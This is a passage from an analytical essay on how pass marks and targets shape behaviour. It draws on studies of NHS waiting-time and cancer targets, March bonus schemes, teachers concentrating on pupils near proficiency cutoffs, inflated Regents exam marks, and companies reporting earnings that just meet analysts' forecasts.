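The earlier findings are mixed. Under the fines of 2011/12, a hospital far below 95% still saved money on every patient it moved out in time, so it still had an incentive to meet the four-hour limit. But staff can meet the limit for a patient who needs a bed only if one is free. On the most crowded days in 2011–13, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, while waits fell by about as much as usual. If wards are fuller now, placeholder admissions have probably become less common, but the finding on waits may not hold at levels of crowding above those in the data.

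The limit also gives hospitals no reason to hurry once a patient has passed it. The fine was the same for a stay of 4 hours 1 minute as for one of 12 hours. This lack of incentive once affected 5% of patients, but it now affects about one in four.

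## Hospitals at the pass mark: planned care, cancer and the March bonus

### One threshold for the patient and one for the hospital

Many health targets, like the four-hour rule, set one threshold for the patient and another for the hospital. In planned care in England, patients should start treatment within 18 weeks of referral, and at least 92% of the people on a trust's waiting list should have waited less than that. The 92% mark can produce its own spike of trusts that only just pass.

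The standard dates from 2012. A trust that missed it could at first be fined up to 2.5% of its healthcare income, and regulators could supervise it more closely or downgrade its rating. The fines ended in 2017/18 because they were making it harder for trusts to clear their backlogs, but the other sanctions remained.

At the end of each month, a trust counts everyone still waiting. Suppose it has 10,000 people on its list and 900 of them have waited more than 18 weeks, so 91% are within the limit. If it treats 109 of the 900, it reaches 92%, whether those patients have waited 19 weeks or 50 and however ill they are. Treating 109 people who joined the list last week instead would lower the figure to 90.9%. The trust would also reach 92% without treating anyone if 1,250 new patients joined the list and nobody else passed 18 weeks.

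### The spike at 92%

Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, looked for a spike at the target in the monthly figures of England's non-specialist acute trusts from January 2016 to September 2021. Each observation was one trust's result for one month, and between 128 and 139 trusts reported in any year. The researchers used a test devised by Cattaneo and colleagues, which estimates the density of results just below the target and just above it. A gap between the two estimates means that the density jumps at the target. The test can detect a jump, but it does not estimate excess mass, so it cannot measure how many trusts moved.

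| Financial year | Median share waiting under 18 weeks | Test statistic | p-value | Treatment types with a significant jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 (three months) | 92% | 6.32 | <0.001 | 6 of 13 |
| 2016/17 | 92% | 9.22 | <0.001 | 9 of 13 |
| 2017/18 | 91% | 9.53 | <0.001 | 3 of 13 |
| 2018/19 | 89% | 8.66 | <0.001 | 5 of 13 |
| 2019/20 | 85% | 6.77 | <0.001 | 5 of 13 |
| 2020/21 | 64% | 1.86 | 0.063 | 2 of 12 |
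| 2021/22 (six months) | 70% | 1.70 | 0.090 | 1 of 10 |

Until 2019/20 the results showed a clear spike at 92%, with few just below the line and a steep drop above it. Ending the fines made little difference, since the spike shrank slightly in 2017/18 but the test statistic did not fall. Quinn and colleagues suspect that trusts wanted to avoid looking worse than their neighbours, which would mean that reputation alone can work as a step reward.

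The results by type of treatment are less consistent. General surgery showed a jump in every year from 2016/17 to 2019/20, while ophthalmology and plastic surgery never did. With 13 tests a year at the 5% level, we would expect fewer than one false positive a year by chance. There were too many jumps before the pandemic for chance to explain, but this is not clear for the last two years.

The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because a trust at 92.1% one month is likely to be close to 92% the next, so twelve readings from one trust carry less information than one reading from each of twelve trusts. The study also had no comparison group of trusts without the 92% target. But Quinn and colleagues cite an earlier study of flu vaccination among NHS staff, which found that when the government changed the target from year to year, the spike of trusts moved with it.

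The spike does not show how trusts reached the target. Quinn and colleagues suggest that trusts chose patients by the target instead of by clinical need, and that the target gives no encouragement to treat people already past 18 weeks. The second point holds for a trust that has reached 92%, but a trust below 92% raises its figure each time it treats such a patient. Trusts can also raise the figure by removing long-waiting cases from the list without treating them, whether to correct errors or to improve the result. The Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS ‘sprint’* (2026), a comment from a health think tank, notes that the monthly waiting-list data did not include the total of these "unreported removals" until April 2026.

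### A line that nobody can reach

The spike disappeared once almost no trust could reach 92%, as the step model predicts. In the first section's example, no gap wider than ten points was worth closing. The median trust was seven points short in 2019/20, so it would still have had a reason to act. In 2020/21 it was 28 points short, and closing the gap would have taken 392 units of effort for a bonus worth 50. If the pandemic also made the figure four times as hard to raise, the widest gap worth closing would shrink to five points.

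When a target is out of reach, a trust loses the incentive to make real improvements as well as the incentive to game. If every percentage point earned the same reward, a trust at 64% would have as much reason to gain a point as a trust at 91%. Quinn and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind, in which staff far from the target conclude that further effort is futile.

The pandemic complicates this explanation. Hospitals cut back planned care severely in 2020, so they lost much of their control over the figure just as the line moved out of reach. The test may also have missed a narrow spike, because so few trusts were near the line in the last two years that it had to include results more than seven points away on either side, compared with about 1.5 points before the pandemic. The test statistics were still in the direction of a jump, and p-values of 0.063 and 0.090 do not rule one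 out.

The years before the pandemic provide limited evidence. Between 2016/17 and 2019/20 the median fell by seven points but the spike shrank only slightly, and a quarter of the results in 2019/20 were still at 91% or above. The spike therefore lasted while many trusts remained close to the target. It cannot have returned since. In September 2026 the national figure was 65.8% and the best large provider, Moorfields Eye Hospital, was at 85.6%, according to Head Topics' *NHS Trust Waiting Times and Cancellations Exposed by Daily Mail Analysis*.

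It is much less certain that trusts gave up. A trust that works hard to get from 60% to 65% doesn't add to the spike at 92%, so the missing spike is equally consistent with trusts giving up and with trusts working hard below the target. Either way, its disappearance is not evidence that hospitals became less willing to game the target.

### Three cancer standards in the same hospitals

Cancer care is a useful comparison because the same trusts face several pass marks at once. Quinn (2024) and two of the same colleagues applied the test to three standards, using monthly data from April 2010 to January 2023.

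| Standard | Patients required to be inside it | Fine per late patient | Median in 2010/11 | Median in 2022/23 | Years with a significant jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist appointment within two weeks of urgent referral | 93% | £200 | 96% | 85% | 3 of 13 |
| First treatment within 31 days of the decision to treat | 96% | £1,000 | 99% | 95% | 3 of 13 |
| First treatment within 62 days of referral | 85% | £1,000 | 88% | 64% | 13 of 13 |

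For the two-week standard, the graphs suggest a spike in most years before the pandemic, but it was statistically significant only in 2013/14, 2016/17 and 2018/19. The 31-day standard produced significant jumps in 2012/13, 2015/16 and, barely, 2022/23. The 62-day standard produced a significant jump every year. The paper's abstract and a conference abstract, *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in NHS England* (Quinn, Bird and Lilford, 2026), both give p-values below 0.01 for every one of those years. The paper's table has values of 0.010 to 0.016 in three of them, but this hardly weakens the finding.

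How close trusts were to the pass mark may explain the difference between the 31-day and 62-day standards. The size of the fine cannot, since it was the same for both. For most of the period the median result on the 31-day standard was two or three points above the pass mark, and a trust that will pass anyway has no reason to do more. On the 62-day standard a quarter of results were at or below the 85% pass mark even in the best years, so many trusts were close enough for a little extra effort to decide whether they passed.

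Quinn proposes two further reasons. The 62-day period includes the first appointment, the tests and the decision to treat, so staff have several chances to speed up a patient who is running late. The target also covers fewer people, only those with a newly diagnosed primary cancer, so one patient's wait can determine whether a trust passes. The data cannot separate these influences.

Small patient numbers could also create some of the spike by themselves. A trust with 20 or 40 patients in a month can land on exactly 85%, since 17 out of 20 is 85%, but landing on exactly 93% requires a multiple of 100 patients. Checking whether results also pile up at 80% and 90%, where nothing is at stake, could test this.

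The 62-day cancer results complicate the idea that a pass mark loses its effect once it is out of reach. In 2022/23 the median result was 64%, the same as for planned care in 2020/21, yet the spike was still there. One possible reason is that the cancer pass mark is lower, and a quarter of results were at 73% or above, within 12 points of it. In planned care the top quarter began 21 points short. Another is that monthly percentages based on few patients swing more, so even a trust that usually fails will sometimes come close to the pass mark. The spike seems to depend on how many trusts come within reach of the pass mark, and the median is only a rough guide to that.

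The cancer spike also persisted in 2020/21, the worst year for planned care, even though the fines were suspended. The pandemic therefore did not remove every spike, although hospitals may have protected cancer treatment better than routine operations.

### Targets that apply to one month

A threshold can also be a date. Since 2023 NHS England, the body that oversees the health service, has set interim four-hour targets below the official 95%. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) lists them as 76% by March 2024 and 78% by March 2025 and March 2026, followed by an annual average of 85% by 2028–29. It notes that a March target does not allow for seasonal variation, since performance is usually worse in winter. Seeing a patient quickly on 1 April instead of 31 March does not help a trust meet the target.

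In a letter to trusts titled *Urgent and emergency care capital incentive scheme*, NHS England offered £2 million each to the ten with the highest four-hour performance in the same month, March 2024, and to the ten that had improved most since January. The next ten improvers would get £1 million each. The trade journal HSJ reported that the offer came only weeks before the deadline and that trust chiefs criticised it.

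The 2024–25 scheme was worth £150 million. Most awards depended on the whole year, but the ten trusts with the highest performance in March (above 78%) and the ten with the largest gain on the previous March could win money for that month alone. For March 2026, trusts could share £80 million. According to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's statement *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026), a trust qualified if its major department dealt with 90% of patients within four hours and kept fewer than 5% for 12 hours or more. The most improved trusts could also qualify if they had fewer 12-hour waits.

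Few could hope to reach 90%. The National Audit Office found that major departments ranged from 44% to 92% across 2025–26. The award for improvement gave the others something to aim for. O'Mahony (2026) told NHS England's board in *Month 12 financial position 2025/26* that 34 trusts in all had become eligible for a share.

When a prize goes to the ten best trusts, nobody knows the threshold until the month is over. Trusts cannot aim to finish exactly on it, so their results are unlikely to spike there. Any distortion should appear as a rise in performance in March and a fall in April.

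### Before, during and after the payment month

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the professional body for emergency doctors, looked for this pattern in the 2024–25 scheme. *Capital Incentive Schemes* (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025) reported that national four-hour performance rose from 73.4% in February 2025 to 75.0% in March. In major departments it rose from 58.4% to 60.9%, and the share of patients spending 12 hours or more there fell from 11.3% to 9.7%. Both measures then worsened in April.

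National four-hour performance dipped very slightly in April, to about 74.8%, a figure implied by the year-on-year changes in NHS England's *Integrated performance report* (2026). The March rise was also unremarkable, at half the size of the rise a year earlier and smaller than the 1.9-point rise between December and January, when no payment was near. Performance kept improving after March 2024, which had its own bonus.

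Some individual trusts changed far more. The trust with the largest gain went from 67.1% in February 2025 to 88.4% in March. Three trusts that had climbed into the top ten in March dropped out in April, losing between 2.3 and 7.1 points. The trust with the largest gain later had the steepest decline, but even if it lost the full 7.1 points in April, it had still kept about two-thirds of its gain by then. At least six trusts were in or near the top ten throughout the two years, and were rewarded for performance they would probably have delivered anyway.

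A clinician at one department that had improved markedly described "intense scrutiny" of decisions, pressure on wards to get patients home, an extra porter and an operations manager who stayed until ten at night. Patients reached the adult wards within four hours for the first time in months. These measures involved no false recording, and the patients who came in March benefited. If this was gaming at all, it was because the department chose March for work it could have done in any month.

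The accounting rules also affected which trusts won. NHS England counted visits to nearby minor-injury units, where nearly everyone leaves within four hours, in a trust's result. It wanted to make trusts more comparable and encourage them to send minor cases elsewhere. Including these visits moved one trust from 93rd to 8th place in the full-year ranking. Eight trusts in the two four-hour top tens had such visits in their figures, and six of them would have missed the top ten without them. These trusts did not need to game anything to gain, because the measure no longer reflected only the major departments it was meant to improve.

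### What the April dip can mean

HSJ's *Performance dips after trusts earn bonus cash* found that most trusts that earned money for March performed worse in the following months. A fall straight after the payment month suggests gaming, because the effect of a temporary push may fade by April, while a lasting improvement, such as a better discharge process, should still work.

Much of that would happen without any gaming. Suppose 120 trusts have the same underlying performance and chance alone moves each monthly figure, with a standard deviation of two points. The ten highest in March would average about 3.7 points above the rest and would, on average, lose that entire lead in April. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any group chosen for an unusually good month. Real trusts differ in lasting ways, so luck matters less for those always near the top and more for those that surge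 into the top ten. Luck could explain a fall of two or three points, but hardly a rise of 21.

Season and staffing matter too. The Nuffield Trust notes that emergency waits often improve between February and March, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. Spring should also have helped in April, but NHS Providers, which represents trusts, reported that emergency departments had their busiest April on record in 2025, and their best April performance in four years. Departments may also be unable to keep using extra porters and having managers work late for long, in which case the dip reflects exhaustion more than calculation.

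Deadlines can produce what looks like a seasonal pattern. NHS England's *Performance and delivery update July 2025* (2025) attributes a slight fall in 62-day cancer performance in April 2025 to the usual seasonal pattern. But cancer targets also tend to fall due in March, and if hospitals push to meet them each year, performance will dip each April.

Boothman and colleagues call the link between the money and the national gains "coincidental rather than causal", but also write that the fall afterwards shows how such incentives motivate perverse behaviour. Both claims can be true only if the bonus affected a few trusts but not the national figure, which is roughly what the data suggest. The College, which speaks for emergency doctors, also has an interest in the matter. It argues that the real remedy is free beds and faster discharge from the wards, and a failed bonus strengthens that argument.

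Planned care provides clearer evidence of a deadline effect. NHS England wanted 65% of patients nationally to be waiting no more than 18 weeks by March 2026, and the figure rose by 2.7 points that month to 65.3%. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of an HSJ analysis, 21 trusts made their entire improvement for the year in March, after their performance had fallen between April and February. The Health Foundation, a research charity, found a rise of 3.8 points from January to March, compared with less than one point in the same months of 2025, so the season cannot explain the difference.

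Extra money paid for part of this push, so some of the rise came from real treatment. The Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) reported that progress stalled in April, but the gain was not lost, and the figure was almost 66% by September. The list grew from 7.11 million cases in March to 7.37 million at the end of August, according to LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels*. New arrivals help keep the percentage up because they count as short waits. Around 65% of cases were within the limit on both dates, so roughly 2.5 million had waited more than 18 weeks in March, and slightly more had by the end of August.

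## School proficiency cutoffs and the pupils near them

### Counting the pupils above a score

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 gave American schools two thresholds much like those of English hospitals, one for each pupil and one for the school. Every state had to test pupils in reading and mathematics from third grade to eighth, roughly ages eight to fourteen, and decide which score on each test counted as proficient. Schools reported the percentage of pupils who reached that score, both overall and within groups such as pupils of one race or those in special education. A school whose percentages stayed below the state's target for the year faced sanctions, and the target had to reach 100% by 2013–14.

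In a school of 100 pupils where the proficiency cutoff is 200, raising ten pupils' scores from 198 to 200 adds ten percentage points to the school's proficiency rate. Raising ten other pupils' scores from 150 to 190 is twenty times as large an improvement but leaves the rate unchanged.

Schools could raise the percentage of pupils who reach the cutoff by giving more teaching to those near it. This would not produce a spike in scores at the cutoff, because luck on the day of the test makes each pupil's score vary. The only sign would be which pupils improved. Altering marks does produce a spike, because a marker can put a score exactly on the cutoff.

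New York State marked its tests for grades three to eight centrally. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found that New York City pupils' scores on these tests were distributed smoothly across the cutoffs, even though a great deal depended on the cutoffs. This is good evidence that nobody altered the marks, but it does not show how teachers divided their time. To study that, researchers have had to look at which pupils improved.

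### Which pupils repay extra teaching

Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, modelled how a school would divide its extra teaching under such a rule. A pupil's score is

t_i = e_i + α_i + ε_i,

where e_i is the extra instruction that pupil i receives, α_i is the pupil's ability and ε_i is luck. All pupils get a minimum of teaching that the district can enforce. Beyond that, each unit of instruction costs the school c, and each pupil who fails brings a penalty. If one more pass saves the school a penalty of P, it should go on teaching a pupil until

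P·f(T − e_i − α_i) = c,

where T is the cutoff and f is the density of luck. The left side is the value of one more unit of teaching, which is the penalty saved multiplied by the rise in the pupil's chance of passing. As in the earlier model with noise, that rise is largest at the cutoff.

Suppose that luck has a standard deviation of ten points, and that one more pass is worth 40 points of instruction to the school. The school should then raise each pupil it helps to an expected score about 9.7 points above the cutoff, where the chance of passing is 83%. A pupil who starts ten points below the cutoff needs 19.7 points of instruction. This raises the chance of passing from 16% to 83%, a gain worth 27 points, so the school provides the help. A pupil who starts 25 points below needs nearly 35 points of instruction for a gain worth only 33, so the school provides none. Only pupils who start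 between about 23 points below the cutoff and 9.7 points above it get extra help.

A stricter cutoff shifts this band upwards. If the state raises the cutoff by ten points, pupils who were between 13 and 23 points below the old one no longer get help, while some stronger pupils who used to be sure to pass now do. The federal Department of Education was urging states to set high standards, and Neal and Schanzenbach warned that this could increase the number of weak pupils whom schools had no reason to help. In their full model, each additional failure brings a larger penalty, so a stricter cutoff would also widen the band somewhat.

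The law's 100% target may not have protected every pupil, though supporters could argue that it left none whom a school could safely ignore. Neal and Schanzenbach doubted that schools took the target seriously, since the law was up for renewal in 2007, and argued that even a credible target would not help pupils already in school. An eighth grader who reads at a fifth-grade level is very unlikely to become proficient within a year, and by ninth grade he usually attends another school.

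### Chicago before and after two reforms

Two reforms tied the assessment of Chicago's public schools to the number of pupils scoring above a cutoff. In 1996 the district began to judge schools by how many pupils exceeded national norms on certain tests, and No Child Left Behind followed in 2002. For each reform, Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth graders who took a test after it with fifth graders who had taken the same test before it, when little depended on the result. They matched the two groups using third-grade scores. The counterfactual comes from the earlier group's results rather than from a curve fitted across a gap. Those results show what a pupil with a given third-grade score would normally achieve two years later, and the difference between that and the later group's results is the estimated effect of the reform.

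The pattern was similar after both reforms. Pupils in the middle of the third-grade score distribution did significantly better than expected, while those at the bottom did no better than expected and sometimes worse. The evidence of gains at the top was mixed. Average scores rose, so anyone looking only at the average would have seen a general improvement.

Results for older pupils suggest that the position of the cutoff mattered. In 1998 Chicago's sixth and eighth graders also faced much lower cutoffs, which decided whether they had to attend summer school and perhaps repeat the year. These were low enough that the weakest pupils had a chance of reaching them. Their estimated gains were never negative, and the sixth graders' gains tended to be larger than the fifth graders' at every level of earlier achievement, though still largest in the middle. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the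 choice of cutoff determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

The older pupils are weaker evidence for that conclusion than the fifth graders are for the basic pattern. Pupils who might have to repeat a year have a reason to work harder whatever their teachers do, so the gains at the bottom may reflect the pupils' own effort. The comparison of fifth graders avoids this problem, but every school in the city changed at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reform from anything else that happened in the same years. Any other cause would need to have helped average pupils but not weak ones on two occasions six years apart, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

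Higher scores also need not mean more learning. A large literature has studied whether gains after such reforms reflect better knowledge of the subject or practice with a particular test, but Neal and Schanzenbach left this question aside.

### How teachers chose

Case studies show what happened in the classroom, which scores do not. Booher-Jennings (2005), in *Below the bubble*, studied an urban elementary school in Texas under the state's own test-based accountability system. Teachers used earlier results to group pupils by ability, then concentrated on those who seemed likely to pass with a moderate amount of extra instruction, whom they called "bubble kids". Booher-Jennings described the practice as educational triage, a term Gillborn and Youdell had coined for similar behaviour in English schools, and concluded that the teachers were trying to create the appearance of improvement.

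Neal and Schanzenbach also cite a study by White and Rosenbaum of a Chicago school that set up an after-school programme after the 1996 reform for pupils scoring close to the cutoffs. Staff at both schools targeted these pupils deliberately. Two case studies cannot establish how common the practice was, but they make it much more plausible that the Chicago test scores reflect decisions by teachers.

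Whether triage counts as gaming depends on where the extra teaching comes from. A bubble pupil who gets extra lessons and passes has probably learned something, just as a patient whom staff hurry through at three hours and fifty minutes does leave sooner. If the school adds lessons without cutting others, nobody loses. At the Texas school, teachers diverted existing resources, so weaker pupils got less help, and the No Child Left Behind Act gave schools no reason to avoid this.

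### Evidence against triage

Other studies found little or no evidence of triage. Springer (2008), in *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, tracked individual pupils' gains while the law was in force. In schools threatened with sanctions, pupils below the proficiency cutoff gained more than expected, and not at the expense of high performers. Ladd and Lauen (2010), in *Status versus Growth*, used ten years of North Carolina records and found little or no sign that failing schools neglected pupils far below the cutoff, contrary to the Chicago result.

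The studies disagree partly because their designs differ. Springer compared schools under heavy pressure with schools under less pressure, as did Ladd and Lauen. If both groups of schools shifted their attention towards pupils in the middle, this comparison would miss the part of the shift they shared. Neal and Schanzenbach compared Chicago's pupils before and after the rules changed, which captures the shared part but also the effects of anything else that changed at the time.

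But the difference in method cannot fully explain the difference in results, because two other studies that compared pupils within a single system did find triage. Neal and Schanzenbach report that Reback, studying Texas in the 1990s, found the largest gains among pupils whose improvement would most raise the school's rating. In England, Burgess and colleagues found that weaker pupils gained less when many of their schoolmates were close to an important cutoff.

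A more promising explanation is how far the weakest pupils were below the cutoff. In the model, a school neglects only the pupils it cannot bring within reach of the cutoff with reasonable effort. Where the cutoff is low, or few pupils are far below it, there may be almost no such pupils, and a school under pressure will concentrate on its weakest pupils because they are the ones who might pass. Chicago had many pupils far below the cutoff. This explanation would reconcile most of the findings, though none of these studies was designed to test it.

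Weak pupils may also benefit in a way that the model leaves out. Lazear, whose argument Neal and Schanzenbach accept, pointed out that a test with narrow, predictable content can encourage pupils who find learning difficult, because they and their teachers can see what they need to master. Hanushek and Raymond found from national test data that accountability narrowed racial gaps in achievement. That could be true even if schools practised triage. Chicago's schools, for example, had few white pupils, so a rise in the city's average could narrow the gap while its weakest pupils, most of them Black or Hispanic, gained nothing.

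Good evidence shows that schools in Chicago and Texas concentrated on pupils near a cutoff, but it does not show that a proficiency count always leads schools to abandon their weakest pupils.

### Altered marks on the Regents exams

New York's high schools had much more control over the result. Pupils there must pass the state's Regents exams, which are marked from 0 to 100, in five core subjects to graduate. A standard diploma required 65 in each subject, while a lower diploma, which the state was phasing out, required 55. For most of the period that Dee and colleagues studied, teachers marked the papers of pupils at their own school. In mathematics and science, state rules also required a second marking of any paper that scored between 60 and 64, so teachers had an official reason to look again at papers that had narrowly failed.

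Dee and colleagues analysed 1.63 million exam papers that about 515,000 New York City pupils took between 2003–04 and 2009–10, counting only the first attempt in each subject. The marks had clear spikes at or just above 55 and 65 and shortfalls just below. They estimated the counterfactual distribution much as in the hospital study, but based the window on the marking rules instead of choosing it by eye. In mathematics a teacher could usually add just enough partial credit to reach 65, so the window ran from 60 to 65. In English, one more point on an essay typically added four points to the final mark and turned a 63 into a 67, so the window had to extend further.

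The excess mass and missing mass were similar in size without further adjustment, and Dee and colleagues averaged the two to estimate the share of papers that teachers had inflated. Across both cutoffs, this was 5.7% of all papers, or 43.9% of those with marks in the windows. The windows include a few passing marks, so the share among papers that would otherwise have failed must be somewhat higher.

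Pupils could not have produced these spikes, since only the markers had the chart that converts raw points into the final mark. Honest correction of errors is also an unlikely explanation, because a second marker looking only for mistakes would lower some marks as well as raise others, and would have no reason to stop at 65. In mathematics and science, almost all the excess fell exactly on 55 and 65. An entirely multiple-choice chemistry exam from June 2001 still showed spikes, but they were clearly smaller than those in comparable exams. This fits the idea that people game marks less when it is harder to justify, because changing a pupil's multiple-choice answer is much more plainly falsification than marking an essay generously.

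### Taking the marking away from the school

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* published analyses of the spikes. That May, the state's Board of Regents ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that had fallen just short. In 2012 New York City had teachers from other schools mark some schools' papers as a trial, and in 2013 it extended this central marking to all its high schools. The figures below are the estimated share of papers within the window at 65 that teachers inflated.

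| June exams | Rules in force | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own teachers mark and may re-mark | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own teachers mark, no re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% (not significant) | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | None detectable | None detectable |

The 2010 figures are higher than the earlier average of 43.9% because they cover only the cutoff at 65, which by then was the one that mattered for nearly all pupils.

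The most informative comparison is between the two groups of schools in 2012. Inflation disappeared in those that lost control of the marking and hardly changed in the others, though both had the same kind of pupils and pass mark. The drop in 2011 is harder to interpret, because the ban on re-marking came only a few months after the newspaper stories, and teachers may have become more careful once they knew that journalists could see the spike. Dee and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether central marking would have been enough without the earlier ban.

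### Pressure on schools or sympathy for pupils

Dee and colleagues found almost no sign that schools produced these spikes to protect their ratings. Federal and city authorities both judged high schools partly by Regents results, and the researchers compared schools under more and less of this pressure.

| Source of pressure | Share inflated under more pressure | Share inflated under less pressure |
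|---|---|---|
| School ratings: years after and before their introduction | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Federal target: schools that missed or met it the year before | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| City grade the year before: D or F, A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Experiment with bonuses: schools with and without them | 41.3% | 44.2% |

The bonus experiment is especially useful because the city chose the schools at random. The city paid up to $3,000 for each unionised staff member if their school met targets that included Regents pass rates. Teachers in those schools inflated slightly fewer marks than teachers elsewhere.

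Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Score inflation seems to have been a practice of particular groups of colleagues. Inflation rates for the two history exams, which the same social studies teachers are likely to mark, were closely correlated across schools, whereas most other pairs of subjects were only weakly related. A school's inflation rate in a subject persisted from one three-year period to the next when the teachers stayed, but the earlier rate barely predicted the later one when they had all left.

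The spike in scores at 55 shrank as that mark became less important for graduation, while the spike at 65 grew. Even if teachers acted out of sympathy, they were responding to a cutoff in their pupils' rewards, and they gained little from it themselves. The height of the spike is therefore not a measure of how much pressure the accountability system put on schools.

Teachers do sometimes respond to their own incentives. Dee and colleagues cite earlier work by Jacob and Levitt, who found manipulated scores in about 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms and showed that manipulation responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. New York may have differed because re-marking a narrow fail was an accepted routine, whereas altering a child's answer sheet was not.

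### What happened to the pupils

Dee and colleagues measured the consequences of the practice by comparing pupils who scored in the window around 65 before and after the reforms ended it. They used pupils with higher marks to account for other changes over the period. The share of pupils in the window who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points, and their graduation rate fell by 4.6 points. Only some of these pupils had depended on an inflated mark, so the effect on each of those was much larger, a 16.7 percentage point increase in the chance of graduating.

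Raising their marks would not have changed whether most of these pupils graduated. Of every 100 whose marks teachers would have raised under the old system, about 50 retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated. Another 23 or so never passed, but would not have graduated even with a raised mark. About 17 failed to graduate because nobody raised their mark. The remaining 10 benefited from failing, because they studied the subject again, passed, and went on to complete the courses for an advanced diploma, which they would not have done if their mark had been raised.

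The estimate for the last group, 9.8 percentage points with a standard error of 5.1, is much less certain than the estimate for graduation, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Two other results support it. After the reforms, more of the pupils who had first scored near 65 reached 70 or 75 within two years, and the increase in advanced courses came from mathematics, where later courses build directly on the introductory one.

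Dee and colleagues estimate that inflation raised the city's graduation rate from 75.6% to 76.6%, or about 1,000 more graduates a year. Inflation varied by school, from 24% of the papers within the windows at a school near the bottom of the range to 56% at one near the top. Among pupils with marks near a cutoff, Black and Hispanic pupils and those with poor behaviour records were less likely to benefit. But because more Black pupils had marks near a cutoff, the practice still narrowed the gap in graduation rates between Black and white pupils by about half a percentage point.

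### From proficiency to growth

In 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act. States must still test the same grades and count proficient pupils, but they have more freedom in how they rate schools. Most now include growth, meaning how much pupils have improved since an earlier test. Ratings also include high school graduation rates, the progress of pupils learning English and at least one other measure, such as attendance.

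Under a pure growth measure, raising a pupil from 150 to 190 counts for far more than raising one from 198 to 200. Neal and Schanzenbach argued in 2007 that accountability could raise the achievement of all pupils only if schools got credit for every improvement. Some states already had federal permission to use more continuous measures, but Neal and Schanzenbach thought difficult design questions remained. For example, a state that gives credit only when a pupil moves up from one performance band to the next replaces the old cutoff with several new ones.

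Texas combines these approaches. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), its A-to-F ratings consider pupils' achievement, their progress, and how the school compares with others that have a similar share of low-income pupils. An F still means that at least 65% of pupils tested below grade level. F grades can lead the state to take over a whole district, as it moved to do in Fort Worth, so a school just above an F has a strong incentive to avoid dropping to one.

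A cutoff for schools has a different effect from one for pupils. If a school's rating depends only on its pupils' average improvement, a school close to an F has a strong reason to improve, but it can do so equally well by helping any pupil. Schools might still game the test, or give up when a better grade is out of reach, but they would have no reason to prefer a pupil at 198 to one at 150. Because federal law requires the formula to include proficiency too, they still have some reason to do so.

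The best evidence on whether growth measures spread teachers' attention comes from before the 2015 law. North Carolina judged its schools by both proficiency and growth, so Ladd and Lauen could compare the two kinds of pressure. Pupils below the proficiency cutoff gained under both, more clearly in mathematics than in reading. Pressure to raise proficiency lowered the reading scores of stronger pupils, by more in total than the weaker pupils gained, while pressure to raise growth did not. The advantage of the growth measure therefore went mainly to pupils already safely above the cutoff.

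There is little evidence from after 2015. States changed their systems at about the same time, which left few places for comparison, and most combined growth and proficiency in a single rating. The pandemic then stopped testing in the spring of 2020, leaving a gap in the earlier scores that a study like the one in Chicago needs.

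## Company earnings that just meet analysts' forecasts

### What one cent is worth

Listed companies in the United States report their results every quarter. The most closely watched figure is earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. Analysts at brokerage firms forecast this figure, and the average of their forecasts, called the consensus, serves as the threshold. Even a company whose profit has doubled misses the threshold if it reports earnings per share below the consensus.

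Suppose a company has 100 million shares and analysts expect it to earn 50 cents a share this quarter. It earns $49.4 million, or 49.4 cents a share. Companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent, so it publishes 49 cents and misses the forecast by a cent. An extra $100,000, or 0.2% of the quarter's profit, would bring earnings to 49.5 cents a share, which rounds up to 50 and meets the forecast.

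The reward for meeting a forecast, unlike the fine for a late patient, is largely informal and depends on how investors, lenders and directors react. Bissessur and Veenman (2016), in *Analyst Information Precision and Small Earnings Surprises*, cite evidence that the extra gain in share price shrinks sharply as a company beats its forecast by more, so a cent matters most right at the forecast. In interviews they quote, several chief financial officers said they would rather meet or slightly beat a target than surprise the market by a lot every quarter.

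Degeorge and colleagues argued that thresholds can matter even if few people care about them. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 25% chance that his board judges him by the threshold, and a 40% chance that such a board would dismiss him for missing it. If he misses, his risk of losing his job is 10%, which may be reason enough to raise reported earnings by the missing cent.

### Breaks at zero, last year's result and the forecast

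The best-known early evidence is in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997), which found that American companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also reported unusually few small falls in earnings and unusually many small rises. To compare companies of different sizes, Burgstahler and Dichev divided earnings by market value, the total price of a company's shares. They then counted companies in bins 0.5% of market value wide, or $500,000 for a company worth $100 million.

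Degeorge and colleagues added the forecast as a threshold and worked in cents per share. They had quarterly data on 5,387 companies from 1974 to 1996, more than 100,000 observations in all, though fewer were usable in many of the tests. They measured how much the (log) share of reports changed from each one-cent bin to the next, then compared the change at the threshold with the changes at ten neighbouring points:

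τ = (change at the threshold − average neighbouring change) / standard deviation of the neighbouring changes.

A value above about 2 suggests a break in the distribution. Degeorge and colleagues also checked whether each break remained among companies that had met or missed the other thresholds.

| Threshold | τ | Where the break appears |
|---|---|---|
| A profit of at least one cent a share | 4.36 | Whether or not the company met the other two |
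| The same quarter of the previous year | 6.61 | Only if the company made a profit |
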